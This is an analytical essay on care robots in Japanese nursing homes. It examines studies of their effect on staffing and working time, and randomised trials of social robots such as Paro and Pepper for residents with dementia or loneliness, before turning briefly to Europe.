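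These homes changed their routines to suit the device. A geriatric health facility cut its night rounds from six to two after it installed monitors. The 80-bed nursing home found that its cameras sent the fewest alerts between two and three in the morning and moved staff breaks to that hour. Neither home could have gained much from the sensors if it had kept its old rounds and breaks. Nationally, 25% of the providers that used monitors had not changed their night rounds.

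Almost all of this testimony concerns sensors, headsets and record software. Two of the nursing homes interviewed also had transfer aids, but the published notes don't describe how staff used them. The ministry chose most of these homes because they claimed technology-linked payments or had permission to run with fewer staff, so they had money at stake. One 50-bed nursing home said the extra income was the biggest effect of claiming the payment.

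The payment may partly explain why monitoring devices stay in use, since a home on the higher tier would lose income if it stopped using them. Lifting machines don't count towards either tier, so a home that leaves one unused loses only what it has already spent on it.

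## Do care robots save labour in Japanese nursing homes?

Care robots have so far saved only a little working time in Japanese nursing homes, and homes that have them employ slightly more people than similar homes that don't. One widely reported estimate of 26% more staff is probably much too high. The government's time studies suggest that sensors and software together save around 2% of a home's working hours. The government's target is 20% by 2040.

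### Homes with robots have more staff

Eggleston and colleagues compared the 223 nursing homes in their 2017 sample that had at least one robot with the 634 that had none. The homes with robots had 87 staff on average, compared with 78 at the others. They were also bigger, had more residents in the two most dependent care levels and were more likely to have a human resources manager. After adjusting for these characteristics and for local conditions, the researchers found 4% more care workers, 7% more nurses and 6% more staff in total at the homes with robots. The gaps range from 3% to 8% when staff are split by type of contract. Some of the gaps, including the one for care workers, could be due to chance.

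Comparing homes with and without robots can't show what effect the robots had, because a growing home may buy robots and hire people at the same time. In an appendix to the working paper, homes that got their first robot in 2017 had about 15% more permanent care workers than homes without robots, and a robot bought that year could hardly have caused the whole difference. Staff shortages would distort the comparison the other way, because a home that can't find workers has more reason to try robots. Homes with robots were also about six percentage points more likely to have hired immigrant workers, which suggests that some short-staffed homes were trying both.

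### How the subsidy comparison works

To get around this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes whether a home gets a robot but has no other effect on how many people the home employs. They chose the subsidies that prefectures offered for buying robots, which in 2017 typically covered half the price, up to 100,000 yen per machine. They divided the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise that year by its number of nursing homes, which gave an average of 0.21 planned robots per home and a range from 0 to 1.16. The Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* describes the subsidy as a "geographic nudge".

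The calculation first estimates how much the plans changed adoption. One more planned robot per home went with a 43 percentage point higher chance of having a robot, so a home in a prefecture with the average plan was about 9 percentage points more likely to have one than a similar home in a prefecture with no plan. The calculation then compares staffing between the same prefectures. The published estimates imply that the home in the average-plan prefecture had about 2.3% more staff. If the plans affected staffing only through robots, the whole difference must have come from the 9% of homes that bought robots because of the subsidy. Staff at those homes must then have risen by 2.3 divided by 0.09, or about 26%.

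By this method, having a robot led to 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and 26% more staff overall. All of the increase was in non-regular workers, who have fixed-term, part-time or other flexible contracts with fewer benefits. The researchers say the number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about 12. The estimated effect on regular staff was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

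Retention also seemed to improve. About a third of managers said that keeping staff was a problem, and having a robot was estimated to make a manager 26 percentage points less likely to say so. Taken literally, this estimate implies that robots solved most of the problem in homes that bought one because of the subsidy.

Eggleston and colleagues attribute the jump from 6% to 26% to the staff shortage. If homes that struggle to hire are more likely to buy robots, the simple comparison understates the robots' benefit, and using the instrument corrects for this. This argument accounts for the direction of the change but doesn't establish whether a gap this large is believable.

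### Twenty-one extra people

The average home in the sample had 80 staff, so 26% is about 21 people. A home counted as having a robot if it had at least one of any type, and the most common type was a monitoring device. A home might therefore have used the subsidy to buy a few bed sensors, yet the estimate implies that it employed about 21 more people as a result.

About 12 of the 21 would be care workers and 3 would be nurses. That leaves around six in other jobs, such as cooking or administration, and there is no obvious reason why a bed sensor would create those.

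Nursing homes would also struggle to pay them. If each of the 21 worked 20 hours a week at 965 yen an hour, the average for care workers in 2017, their wages would come to about 21 million yen a year. The subsidy was worth at most 100,000 yen per robot. Nursing homes can't raise their prices and are almost always full, and the study found no significant effect on revenue growth.

The researchers' survey counts people, not hours, so they accept that the amount of work may not have changed if homes replaced full-time staff with a larger number of part-timers. They suggest that monitoring devices may have made it easier to organise part-time work, which the Japan Nursing Association encourages as a way to reduce stress.

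The answer holds only if the part-timers worked short hours. About 53 of the 80 staff were regular employees. If the new workers did half a normal week each, a home would have had to replace 21 regular employees with 42 part-timers to gain 21 people with no change in total hours. That would cut regular staff by 40%, but the study's margin of error excludes a fall of more than about a quarter. To stay within that margin, the new staff would have had to average no more than two days a week.

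The 26% estimate also has a wide margin of error, from about 5% to 46%. Near the bottom of that range, the home would have only four extra people, and it's easy to believe that hours didn't change. I would put little weight on the exact figure, because the data are compatible with a modest effect.

### Why the estimate is fragile

The second step of the calculation divides a difference in staffing between prefectures by 0.09, which multiplies it by about 11. This also magnifies staffing differences with other causes. If homes in prefectures with big robot plans had 1% more staff for some unrelated reason, the estimated effect of robots would rise by about 11 percentage points.

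There are two reasons to suspect such differences. Municipalities begin their plans by asking local nursing homes whether they intend to buy robots, so a high number partly reflects how ambitious those homes already were. The fund that provides the money also pays for other measures, including recruiting care workers and improving facilities. Officials worried about their prefecture's care workforce might spend more on all of these measures, including robots, and spend the money better.

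Eggleston and colleagues anticipated both problems. They adjusted for what each prefecture's fund spent on securing workers and on facilities, the projected number of older people in 2040, and the staff shortages that other nearby homes reported. When they compared prefectures that subsidised robots with those that didn't, they found no clear differences in population, wages or the job market. But Japan has only 47 prefectures, and the comparison used about 20 characteristics at once, so it could have missed quite large differences.

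They then reran the analysis in several ways:

| Version of the analysis | Care workers | Nurses | All staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | +28% | +39% | +26% |
| 2016 subsidy plans in place of 2017 plans | +32% | +43% | +38% |
| Adjusting for the other services each provider runs | +23% | +38% | +28% |
| Special nursing homes only | +33% | +59% | +23% (could be chance) |

The result is more credible because it doesn't depend on one particular choice. But every version relies on the same kind of subsidy plan, so if the plans are a bad instrument, the estimates in all four rows are wrong. The researchers also tried to use 2018 data, but by then so many prefectures offered subsidies that the plans no longer predicted which homes had robots.

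In another table in the working paper's appendix, the researchers adjusted only for the prefecture and for fixed features of the home, such as its location and type of owner. The estimated effect on the number of care workers was then about −5% and could have been zero. It became +28% once they also adjusted for how many residents the home had at each care level. This adjustment is reasonable, because a bigger home needs more staff. To check that robots weren't changing the mix of residents, the researchers looked at 805 homes in a separate survey and found no significant change over a year. Still, because the estimate changes so much with one set of controls, it deserves less confidence than its statistical significance suggests.

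The shift towards non-regular staff appears in every version of the analysis that adjusts for prefecture, with or without resident numbers. So the study gives better evidence that robots changed the mix of contracts than that they raised the total number of staff. It doesn't settle whether the change was good for workers.

The study also can't show which types of robot mattered, because the researchers used the same subsidy plans to estimate each type's effect separately. Converted exactly, the results imply that a monitoring or communication device multiplies a home's number of non-regular care workers by nearly five and that a transfer aid multiplies it by nearly 19, but no home hired on that scale. The estimate is larger for transfer aids because fewer homes had them, so the method divided the same difference in staffing by a smaller difference in adoption.

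The study's main analysis covers only 2017, so it could not compare "staffing trends", although the Shorenstein Center's article says it did. The article also says that the researchers could "confidently isolate" the effect of the technology, but the paper says that the causal effects need further probing.

Managers with robots were less likely to call retention a problem, but the 2017 data don't show a statistically significant fall in the rate at which care workers left. The estimated rate was about 4 percentage points lower, from a base of 15%, with a margin of error several times as large as that difference. Robots could plausibly help retention by making the job less exhausting. When the researchers surveyed more than 700 managers in January 2020, 86% agreed that wearable transfer aids reduce the physical burden on staff, and 72% agreed that monitoring devices relieve mental stress.

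### A smaller estimate from 2020 to 2022

Three of the four researchers had meanwhile collected better data. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) uses their surveys of Japanese nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022, which let them see how the same homes changed. They asked how many robots each home had and, in the second survey, how much of each task the robots did.

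According to the summary the three wrote for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, a home with 10% more robots had 0.24% more staff. Doubling the number of monitoring devices, from an average of 7.7, was associated with 3% more caregivers, or about 1.2 people. As in the earlier study, the link was strongest for non-regular workers. Staff turnover also fell as homes added robots.

Many of the same researchers produced both the figure of 1.2 extra caregivers and the figure of 21 extra staff. The figures differ partly because the 2017 study compares homes that have any robot with homes that have none, whereas the later study measures the effect of adding robots to homes that already have some. The first few sensors may have a larger effect than the next few.

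This can't account for most of the gap, though. At 3% per doubling, a home would need more than eight doublings, or over 300 times as many devices, to have 28% more care workers. Going from one device to eight would add only about 9%.

The method matters more. The later study reports associations adjusted for features of the homes and their areas, and the 2017 study's simple comparison gave similarly small numbers. Only the instrumental-variable estimate was 26%. That method measures the effect on homes that bought a robot because of the subsidy, and these may have gained unusually much. Alternatively, the prefectures may have differed in some other way, and dividing by 0.09 would have magnified the difference. I think the second explanation is more likely, mainly because it's hard to see how a subsidised sensor could lead a home to take on 21 people.

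The later study also has weaknesses. Good management might lead a home both to keep its staff and to buy robots, and the surveys were conducted before and after the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted staffing everywhere. Together, the two studies can support an effect of about a few percent at most, whichever way the causation runs.

Neither study suggests that homes with robots employ fewer people. The robots may still save time, which homes that are short of staff may use to give more care. Lee and colleagues found that as robots took over more of a task, care workers moved their effort towards "human touch" work. Homes with more monitoring devices and transfer aids also had more residents and longer waiting lists. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024) reports that productivity and revenue were 2% higher after adoption, although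 the 2017 study found no such gain in revenue.

Extra staff help a nursing home with vacancies, but they are less useful to the government, which needs care to take fewer hours per resident. The best evidence on hours worked comes from time studies.

### Minutes saved per shift

In a time study, staff or observers record how long each task takes before and after a home introduces a device. The health ministry lists four results in *Trends in Care Technology Policy*. I calculated the last two columns for shifts of 8 and 16 hours, both of which Japanese homes use at night.

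| Technology | Time saved | Share of an 8-hour shift | Share of a 16-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring devices | 17 minutes per night worker (average of 38 homes) | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Record software | 6 minutes per worker per shift (average of 9 homes) | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Toileting sensors | 3 minutes per worker per shift | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Transfer aids | 9 minutes of staff time per toileting visit, when one worker replaces two | Depends on the number of visits | Depends on the number of visits |
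| Official target for 2040 | 20% of working time | 96 minutes | 192 minutes |

The monitoring figure covers both direct care and walking round to check on people. The toileting sensors save time because staff make fewer unnecessary trips to the toilet with residents. The ministry doesn't say how many homes tested the last two technologies. Homes that volunteer for such trials are probably keener on the technology than average, so the savings elsewhere may be smaller.

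Seventeen minutes is about a sixth of the saving the target would require on an 8-hour night shift and about a tenth of the saving it would require on a 16-hour one. Most shifts are during the day, when monitoring devices save little time.

A nursing home with 90 residents and 45 full-time direct-care staff, the average ratio in special nursing homes, would have about 32 shifts a day if staff worked five-day weeks. If all shifts were 8 hours long, five were at night, and the savings from the three kinds of sensor and software added up, each night worker would save 26 minutes and each day worker 9. The total would be a little over 6 of the 256 hours worked each day, or 2.4%, which is about an eighth of the target.

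The home would need to save another 45 hours a day to reach 20%. At 9 minutes per visit, transfer aids could save that much if they let one worker instead of two handle about 300 toileting visits a day. That is more than three a day for every resident, including those who wear nappies and never use the toilet. Fetching the machine can also cancel the saving. Eggleston and colleagues describe a government pilot in 40 homes where care workers said that free-standing lifting machines took time to use.

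In its 2025 budget for care technology, the ministry concentrated support on monitoring devices, record software and headsets because, it said, these have been shown to reduce working time. Lifting machines are still eligible for subsidies, but the ministry doesn't make that claim for them.

### Can homes reach 20%?

The strongest evidence for the government's side is an indicator in the same document. The ministry expects homes on the higher tier of its technology payment, and those with permission to run with fewer staff, to cut their total working time by 25%. It says this matches the rate of change in a fiscal 2022 pilot. If some homes have already managed 25%, a national target of 20% by 2040 looks less unrealistic than it does from the 2.4% above alone.

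I'm not sure how to reconcile the two numbers, but the most likely explanation is that the pilot homes did much more than install devices. Homes on the higher tier have to use the technology and also divide up tasks differently, for example by giving some to care assistants. In the health ministry's 2025 survey, 39% of providers employed paid care assistants, and of those, 84% used them for cleaning and tidying and 69% for changing sheets and making beds. Because the assistants take over this work, a home can cut its care workers' hours by a lot while its total hours fall much less. The few homes that claim the higher tier are probably also the ones best able to reorganise.

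Providers that claimed either tier reported 4.7 hours of overtime per worker per month, and those on the higher tier reported 4.0, compared with the Care Work Foundation's figure of 6.8 for care providers generally. Better-run homes probably have less overtime with or without sensors. Even if technology caused the whole gap between 4.7 and 6.8, it would save about two hours in a working month of roughly 160, or a little over 1%. Abolishing overtime altogether would save about 4%.

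The government doesn't expect quick results either. Another of its indicators tracks staffing in nursing homes and specified facilities, with planned changes from 2023 of 1.3% by 2026, 8.1% by 2029 and 33.2% by 2040. The ministry presumably means the number of residents per worker, so the 2040 figure would mean 25% fewer workers for each resident. Three-quarters of the improvement would have to come after 2029, from devices or ways of working that most homes don't have yet.

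### Night rounds and night staffing

Of the 2,705 providers in the 2025 survey that were using monitoring devices, only 90 (3.3%) had reduced the number of people on duty at night. If the devices saved enough labour to replace people, night staffing ought to fall, because night staff spend much of their time going from room to room and sensors can show which rooms don't need a visit.

Many more had changed how the night staff work. The ministry let providers choose more than one answer:

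| What changed at night | Share of providers using monitors |
|---|---|
| Visit rooms according to each resident's condition, in place of fixed rounds | 40.4% |
| Make rounds less often | 35.8% |
| Limit rounds to certain residents or areas | 20.8% |
| Change the route between rooms | 9.8% |
| Move some night work to the daytime | 4.7% |
| Have fewer staff on duty | 3.3% |
| No change to rounds | 25.0% |

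Even so, 77.6% still make regular rounds, and only 20% rely entirely on individual visits, for example when a sensor goes off. Some of the 40.4% who say they replaced fixed rounds must therefore still make them in part of the home or for part of the night.

Staff may have good reasons to keep doing rounds. A sensor can detect that someone has got out of bed, but most can't detect that a nappy needs changing or that a resident should be turned to prevent bed sores. Sensors can also add visits. One geriatric health facility with a sensor on every bed told the ministry that some residents set off the alert so often that staff had to keep going back to their rooms. It has since used a subsidy to add some cameras, so that staff can check on a resident before going to the room.

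The small size of night teams is a bigger obstacle. At 17 minutes saved per worker, it takes 28 night workers on 8-hour shifts to free up the equivalent of one person, or 56 on 16-hour shifts, and nursing homes have far fewer than that. A home with four people on at night saves 68 minutes in total. To manage with three, it would have to save a quarter of the night's work, and those three would still have to cope if two residents fell at once.

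About two-thirds of the providers with monitoring devices said the devices had made work more efficient, and 78% said they had reduced physical or mental strain on staff. This is consistent with staff using the time saved to rest or work less hurriedly. One specified facility, where staff used to work 16-hour nights, reorganised around the technology and added 8-hour night shifts alongside the longer ones, and staff could finally take a nap. It hopes to move entirely to 8-hour nights, but managers say that with so few staff, it is hard to draw up a rota that doesn't leave those on nights anxious.

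## Do care robots help older people?

A nursing home might keep a robot that saves no time if it helped residents. Companion robots seem to calm some people with dementia slightly, but most of the trials are weak. In the largest trial, a plush toy did about as well as a robot seal except at holding residents' attention. There is less evidence on robots that monitor, lift or steady people. Japanese homes that added robots reported using restraints less and seeing fewer bed sores, but mobility robots were associated with more falls. Neither finding shows that the robots caused the change.

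### What the newest reviews found

In *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, Kim and Jeon (2026) found 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants in a search up to April 2026. All the care robots in their review are social robots, such as Paro, Pepper and robotic cats. They excluded non-social machines, such as rehabilitation exoskeletons. Only 14 of the trials involved older people with dementia or milder cognitive problems, and nine involved children with autism.

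The meta-analysis pooled trial results for each of seven outcomes and expressed them as standardised effects, meaning the difference between the groups divided by the spread of scores among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The benefit was statistically significant only for neuropsychiatric symptoms, which include agitation, delusions, anxiety and apathy. The effect was 0.44 across six trials with 650 people, which means that the average person with a robot does better than about two-thirds of those without one.

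The result is fragile. Kim and Jeon removed each of the six trials in turn, and in five cases the remaining trials no longer showed a significant effect. They also estimated that the effect in a new setting would fall between −0.42 and 1.30, so a home that bought a robot because of these trials could see a large benefit, no effect, or some harm. They concluded that the evidence doesn't yet support routine use.

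*Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers only dementia and reaches a different conclusion about which symptoms improve. In this table, positive numbers favour the robot and the brackets give the margin of error.

| Outcome | Kim and Jeon | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) | 0.09 (−0.16 to 0.35) |
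| Agitation | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) | 0.36 (0.17 to 0.56) |
| Depression | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.54) |
| Quality of life | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) | 0.05 (−0.30 to 0.41) |
| Cognitive function | 0.18 (−0.62 to 0.98) | 0.09 (−0.09 to 0.26) |

The two reviews disagree less than they seem to, because their estimates for agitation are almost the same. Kim and Jeon's margins of error are wider because they used a stricter method for small numbers of trials. Their figure for neuropsychiatric symptoms also partly repeats the one for agitation, since three of the six trials contributed a score for agitation or anxiety rather than for symptoms in general. A reasonable reading of both reviews is that robots reduce agitation by about a third of a standard deviation, if the trials are sound.

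Kim and Jeon rated none of the 34 trials as having a low risk of bias, mainly because residents and staff can tell who has the robot. Fan and colleagues also found less anxiety with robots, but from only two trials with 102 people. In one of those, an American trial of Paro, the published table and abstract are inconsistent about whether scores rose or fell. Kim and Jeon assumed that residents had improved, and without that trial their one significant result is no longer significant either. Their review also contains errors, including a paragraph that attributes the Australian trial's agitation result to a trial in Hong Kong.

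The reviews aren't independent either. The 15 publications that Fan and colleagues included come from only nine trials, and both reviews' agitation figures rely on the same Australian and Norwegian trials. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* (2025) counted 16 systematic reviews of robots for people with dementia or milder impairment, so another review of the same trials would add little. All 16 compared the robots with usual care, a comparison that can't show whether something cheaper would have worked as well.

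### Paro against a plush toy

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) made that comparison in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, a trial in 28 Australian care homes with 415 residents who had dementia. They randomly assigned nine homes to Paro, ten to a plush toy (a Paro with its robotic features disabled) and nine to usual care. Residents in the first two groups got the seal for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. An assistant handed it over with a scripted introduction, left, and came back to collect it.

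In earlier trials, a person encouraged residents to play with the robot, so nobody could tell whether the robot or the attention helped. Leaving residents alone with the robot seal removed that problem. Assessors who didn't know about the other groups coded videos of each resident before and during a session, and care staff filled in a questionnaire about the resident's agitation over the previous two weeks.

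The table gives the results after ten weeks, with standardised effects where the difference was statistically significant.

| Outcome | Paro compared with toy | Paro compared with usual care | Toy compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More with Paro (0.61) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Talking, to or about the seal | More with Paro (0.29) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
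| Pleasure | No clear difference | More with Paro (0.20) | No clear difference |
| Neutral expression | No clear difference | Less with Paro (0.18) | Less with toy (0.20) |
| Agitation on video | No clear difference | Less with Paro (0.12) | No clear difference |
| Agitation reported by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Paro held residents' attention better than the toy. Only Paro beat usual care on agitation, but the toy produced about 60% of Paro's reduction, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from the electronics, because the margin of error is wide enough that Paro's true advantage over the toy could be as large as its whole measured advantage over usual care. Even that advantage was tiny, with an effect of only 0.12.

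The videos covered the minutes when residents had the seal in front of them, while the questionnaire covered two weeks of ordinary life. The results may differ because Paro calmed people only while they held it. Poor data could also explain the difference, since many staff didn't fill in the questionnaire and its reported changes cover only 209 of the 415 residents.

Novelty also played a part. In the first week residents showed clearly more pleasure with Paro than with the toy (an effect of 0.59), but by the fifth week the difference was no longer significant. Between the first and tenth weeks, the extra time residents spent looking at the seal fell by about a quarter with Paro and by 40% with the toy. Five weeks after the sessions ended, Moyle and colleagues found almost no lasting effect of either.

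Paro may also have done some harm, as residents with the robot showed more anger than those in usual care in weeks one and five. Judging by the videos, a few people accounted for most of the anger. They were annoyed because the session interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling the seal, or the assistant took it away.

*The Cost-Effectiveness of Using PARO, a Therapeutic Robotic Seal, to Reduce Agitation* (2018) compared the costs of Paro and the toy within the same trial. Paro cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the toy cost $37.26 more. Each point of improvement on the staff questionnaire cost $13.01 with Paro and $12.85 with the toy. Since the groups didn't differ reliably on that questionnaire, both ratios could reflect chance. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a home with limited resources could use a soft toy. Their toy had the same fur as Paro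 and the same weight, about that of a newborn baby, so a lighter toy from a shop might work less well.

Simpler robots might be another cheap substitute. A British trial gave care homes robotic cats and dogs, sold as Joy for All pets, and let staff use them as they liked for four months. Kim and Jeon calculated an effect of 1.05 on neuropsychiatric symptoms, the largest of their six trials. But the trial had only 63 residents, compared the robots with usual care, and found no significant difference in how well residents communicated. *Artificial intelligence-enabled social robots for facilitating social interactions in patients with dementia* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies, and this communication result was the only one that showed no clear social benefit. Nine of the 16 studies had no control group, and one had two participants.

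### Group sessions led by a nurse

A Norwegian trial tested Paro as a group activity. It covered 60 residents in ten nursing home units, most of them with moderate to severe dementia. In some units, local nurses trained for the purpose led half-hour sessions twice a week for 12 weeks, while the other units continued as usual.

The groups didn't differ significantly on agitation or depression when the sessions ended, but they did three months later. The change in scores favored the Paro groups by about 5.5 points on an agitation scale and 3.9 points on a depression scale, partly because the control group got worse. The confidence interval for the agitation difference ran from 0.06 to 10.97, so it barely excluded zero.

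A benefit that appears only after the robot has gone is hard to explain. The sessions may have slowed a decline that took months to show. But the researchers tested two outcomes at two points in time, which made a significant result by chance more likely, and with so few units, a change of staff in one or two could also have affected the results. The Australian trial, seven times as large, found no comparable benefit five weeks after its sessions ended.

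The nurse may also have mattered more than the robot. Another Norwegian trial, *Effect of animal assisted interventions on depression, agitation and quality of life*, used the same schedule with 58 residents, but with a live dog and a dog handler in place of Paro and a nurse. It also reported significant effects on depression and quality of life. Nobody randomised residents between the dog and the robot, so the two trials can't be compared directly, but both fit the idea that a regular small-group activity benefits people.

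Studies differ on who benefits most. In the Norwegian Paro trial, the sessions made a clear difference to quality of life only among residents with severe dementia, whose quality of life held steady. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study of a ten-week Paro programme in which residents with milder dementia and less agitation benefited more. The researchers in that study advised against using Paro with highly agitated people.

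If a robot needs a nurse beside it, it adds to the staff's work. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (2026) tested sessions that residents ran themselves, with 85 people in six group homes. Homes that offered Paro three times a week for a month reported a lower burden on caregivers than homes that offered it once a week. Symptoms improved by about two points more in the homes with three sessions, but this could have been chance. Every home had a Paro, so the trial can't show whether three sessions a week are better than none.

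### Robots that talk

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the robot Pepper in residents' rooms in eight English care homes and one Japanese one. The trial randomly assigned residents to a Pepper that adapted to their culture from the start, a Pepper with a more limited version of the software, or usual care. Those with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, in which they could chat with it, play games and music, or call their families.

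Emotional wellbeing improved more among residents with the culturally adapted robot than among those in usual care, and the difference was fairly large. Loneliness fell slightly with either robot, but not significantly. Only 33 people completed the trial, and three were Japanese. The health questionnaire has eight scales, and the researchers also measured loneliness. If those nine outcomes were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as the wellbeing finding about one time in six.

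The trial also suggests that such a robot would suit few residents. Staff at the nine homes nominated 134 people as suitable. The researchers invited 99 of them, and 45 agreed. The most common reason for refusing was tiredness. Pepper turned to face the resident but didn't move around the room, and researchers monitored each session by video from nearby.

Lim and Oh (2025), *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression*, tested a longer programme with PIO, another social robot, for people with dementia at two Korean day centres. The 33 people who took part in twelve 50-minute sessions gained 3.9 points on a cognitive test, compared with 0.1 among 33 in usual care. The usual-care group had no equivalent structured activity, so the study can't separate the robot's effect from that of the sessions.

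### Loneliness

The evidence on loneliness looks better but has weaknesses. *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) pooled 19 studies with 1,083 older people and found a standardised reduction in loneliness of 0.59. Eleven of the studies had no control group and only measured loneliness before and after, and some of the studies tested voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa rather than robots.

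The eight controlled studies found a larger reduction, 0.88, which Mehrabi and Ghezelbash attribute to the ability of better-designed studies to detect the true effect. But a single Turkish trial of a robotic cat may have pulled the average up. It had 18 hospital patients in each group, supplied four of the 20 controlled estimates, and found a far larger reduction than the other studies.

A statistical test also suggested that small studies with disappointing results were missing. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash reply that few bad results should be expected, because a robot is unlikely to make anyone much lonelier. But this doesn't account for studies that found no change, which are the most likely to go unpublished. If such studies exist, the true effect is smaller than 0.59.

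Robotic pets may reduce loneliness more than conversational robots do. *Digital bridges to social connection* (2025) found a large effect for robotic pets (1.17) and almost none for conversational robots (0.08). Each figure comes from only two studies, and one of the conversational robot studies involved younger people with mental health problems.

In the most careful recent trial of a talking robot, human operators wrote much of what the robot said. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in and around Tokyo. Half received a small robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks. When participants spoke to it, an operator read or heard the message and wrote a reply, which the robot spoke aloud. Operators were available day and night, and participants exchanged messages about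 five times a day on average.

Among the 68 who finished, loneliness fell 3.1 points more with the robot than without it, on a scale from 20 to 80. When planning the trial, Murayama and Takase had treated 7 points as a meaningful difference. The control group received nothing during the four weeks, so a daily phone call from the same operators might have worked equally well. Such a service still needs staff, although one operator can presumably serve many people.

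Language models could replace the operators, but there is little evidence so far. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes interviews with 25 people in London and Osaka about a companion robot that used a language model. They liked the idea of company but raised concerns about slow replies, clumsy turn-taking and shallow conversation, and some worried that the robot would replace human contact.

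### Sensors, restraints and falls

For devices that help with physical care, the main evidence on how residents fare comes from the same 2020 and 2022 surveys of Japanese nursing homes that produced the staffing results. Lee and colleagues found that homes used fewer restraints and had fewer bed sores as they adopted more robots. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they add that the link was strongest for monitoring devices and that mobility robots were associated with more falls. The summary gives the direction of these changes but not their size.

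The result for restraints is plausible. Staff sometimes use belts or bed rails so that residents who are likely to fall can't get up alone, and a bed sensor gives them another option. Fewer restraints could also mean fewer bed sores, because people get them when they can't move. If so, the two improvements aren't separate pieces of evidence.

These are associations, and several things other than robots could produce them. A manager who wants to stop using restraints might buy sensors, retrain staff and review each resident's care in the same year. Homes that added robots also had more caregivers and lower staff turnover, and preventing bed sores mostly depends on having staff to turn residents regularly. Managers reported the results, and those who had just spent money on sensors may have paid closer attention to the problems the sensors were meant to solve. Covid-19 also disrupted care between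 the two surveys.

The findings on falls are just as hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that vulnerable residents may fall when they use new devices to become more mobile. But homes that buy walking aids probably have more residents who can walk, and those residents are the ones at risk of falling. A home may also buy the devices because falls there are already rising.

Mobility robots could be worth having even if they cause falls. A home where nobody leaves their bed has few falls, but most people would not want to live there. A count of falls alone would make a device that got people walking again look dangerous, so a fair assessment would also need to measure how much more residents walked, how often they fell per hour on their feet, and how many were seriously hurt.

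### Walking, toileting and lifting

The reviews of social robots can't fill this gap, because none of the trials in Kim and Jeon's review or Fan and colleagues' review tested a machine that lifts, steadies or washes people, or that predicts when they need the toilet. The trial closest to rehabilitation in Kim and Jeon's review involved stroke patients who had lost awareness of one side of their surroundings. They improved a good deal (an effect of 1.13), but on a narrow test that has little to do with walking or washing.

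Hospitals have run randomised trials of robotic gait trainers, mostly with people recovering from strokes, who work with a therapist for a limited period and have some function to regain. Good results with these patients wouldn't show that a motorised walker helps a nursing home resident with advanced dementia.

The government's figure for toileting sensors measures only staff time. Residents would care more about whether they had fewer accidents, spent less time in a wet nappy or could go back to using the toilet. A sensor could save staff time and still leave residents worse off, for example if staff stopped offering to take residents to the toilet unless a sensor alerted them. A fair test would compare the sensor with regular prompting by staff, which needs no device.

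Lifting machines could help residents by preventing falls and skin tears during transfers, but could harm them if the slings hurt or frightened them. The survey answers about transfer aids concern the effects on staff, and the Cato summary reports no specific effect of these devices on residents' health. Workers at Sakura objected that machine lifting was disrespectful to residents, but finding out how many residents agreed would take interviews or careful observation.

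### What the trials measure

Kim and Jeon's review covers seven outcomes: neuropsychiatric symptoms, agitation, depression, quality of life, cognition, stress and pain, and social skills. Several of these affect staff as well as residents. An agitated resident takes up a worker's time, but one who sits quietly and unhappily in her room may not. A robot could therefore score well by making people easier to look after.

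Engagement is an even looser measure, because researchers often count attention to the robot. In one Japanese study reviewed by Wang and colleagues, 77 people took part in a half-hour programme with a humanoid robot, and the researchers judged their response good largely because they looked at it. A Norwegian study of Paro groups also measured how residents interacted with each other, which arguably matters more. Between the second and tenth weeks, the share of time residents spent talking to the Paro on their lap fell from 9.0% to 6.7%, while the share they spent smiling or laughing at each other rose from 0.8% to 1.5%.

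Staff in *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* (2026) similarly described taking robotic pets into the rooms of withdrawn residents to start conversations, including with some who normally didn't let staff in.

Few of these trials measured dignity or independence, although the Japanese government says care robots should help people do more for themselves. The trials were also short. Most of those in Kim and Jeon's review measured outcomes when the programme ended, at 16 weeks or less, and none of the loneliness studies reported a programme longer than 12 weeks. They therefore can't show whether a robot still helps a long-stay resident in the second year.

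Nearly all the trials also added a robot to the care that residents were already getting. The CARESSES team told staff to work as normal and not to rely on Pepper. A short-staffed home might instead use a robot in place of time with a worker, and those trials did not test how that would affect residents. Moyle and colleagues advise against using robots this way and suggest saving Paro for times when staff are busy elsewhere.

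## What has happened to care robots in Europe?

European care providers have adopted sensors and software, as Japanese ones have, but few robots that feed people or keep them company. Lifting machines are more common, at least in Denmark, where local authorities had more than 29,000 ceiling hoists in use at the end of 2016. A ceiling hoist is a motor on an overhead rail that raises a person in a sling. A worker controls every movement, so it isn't a care robot in the strict sense, but it does the lifting that Japan has been trying to give to robots since 2012.

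### What the statistics cover

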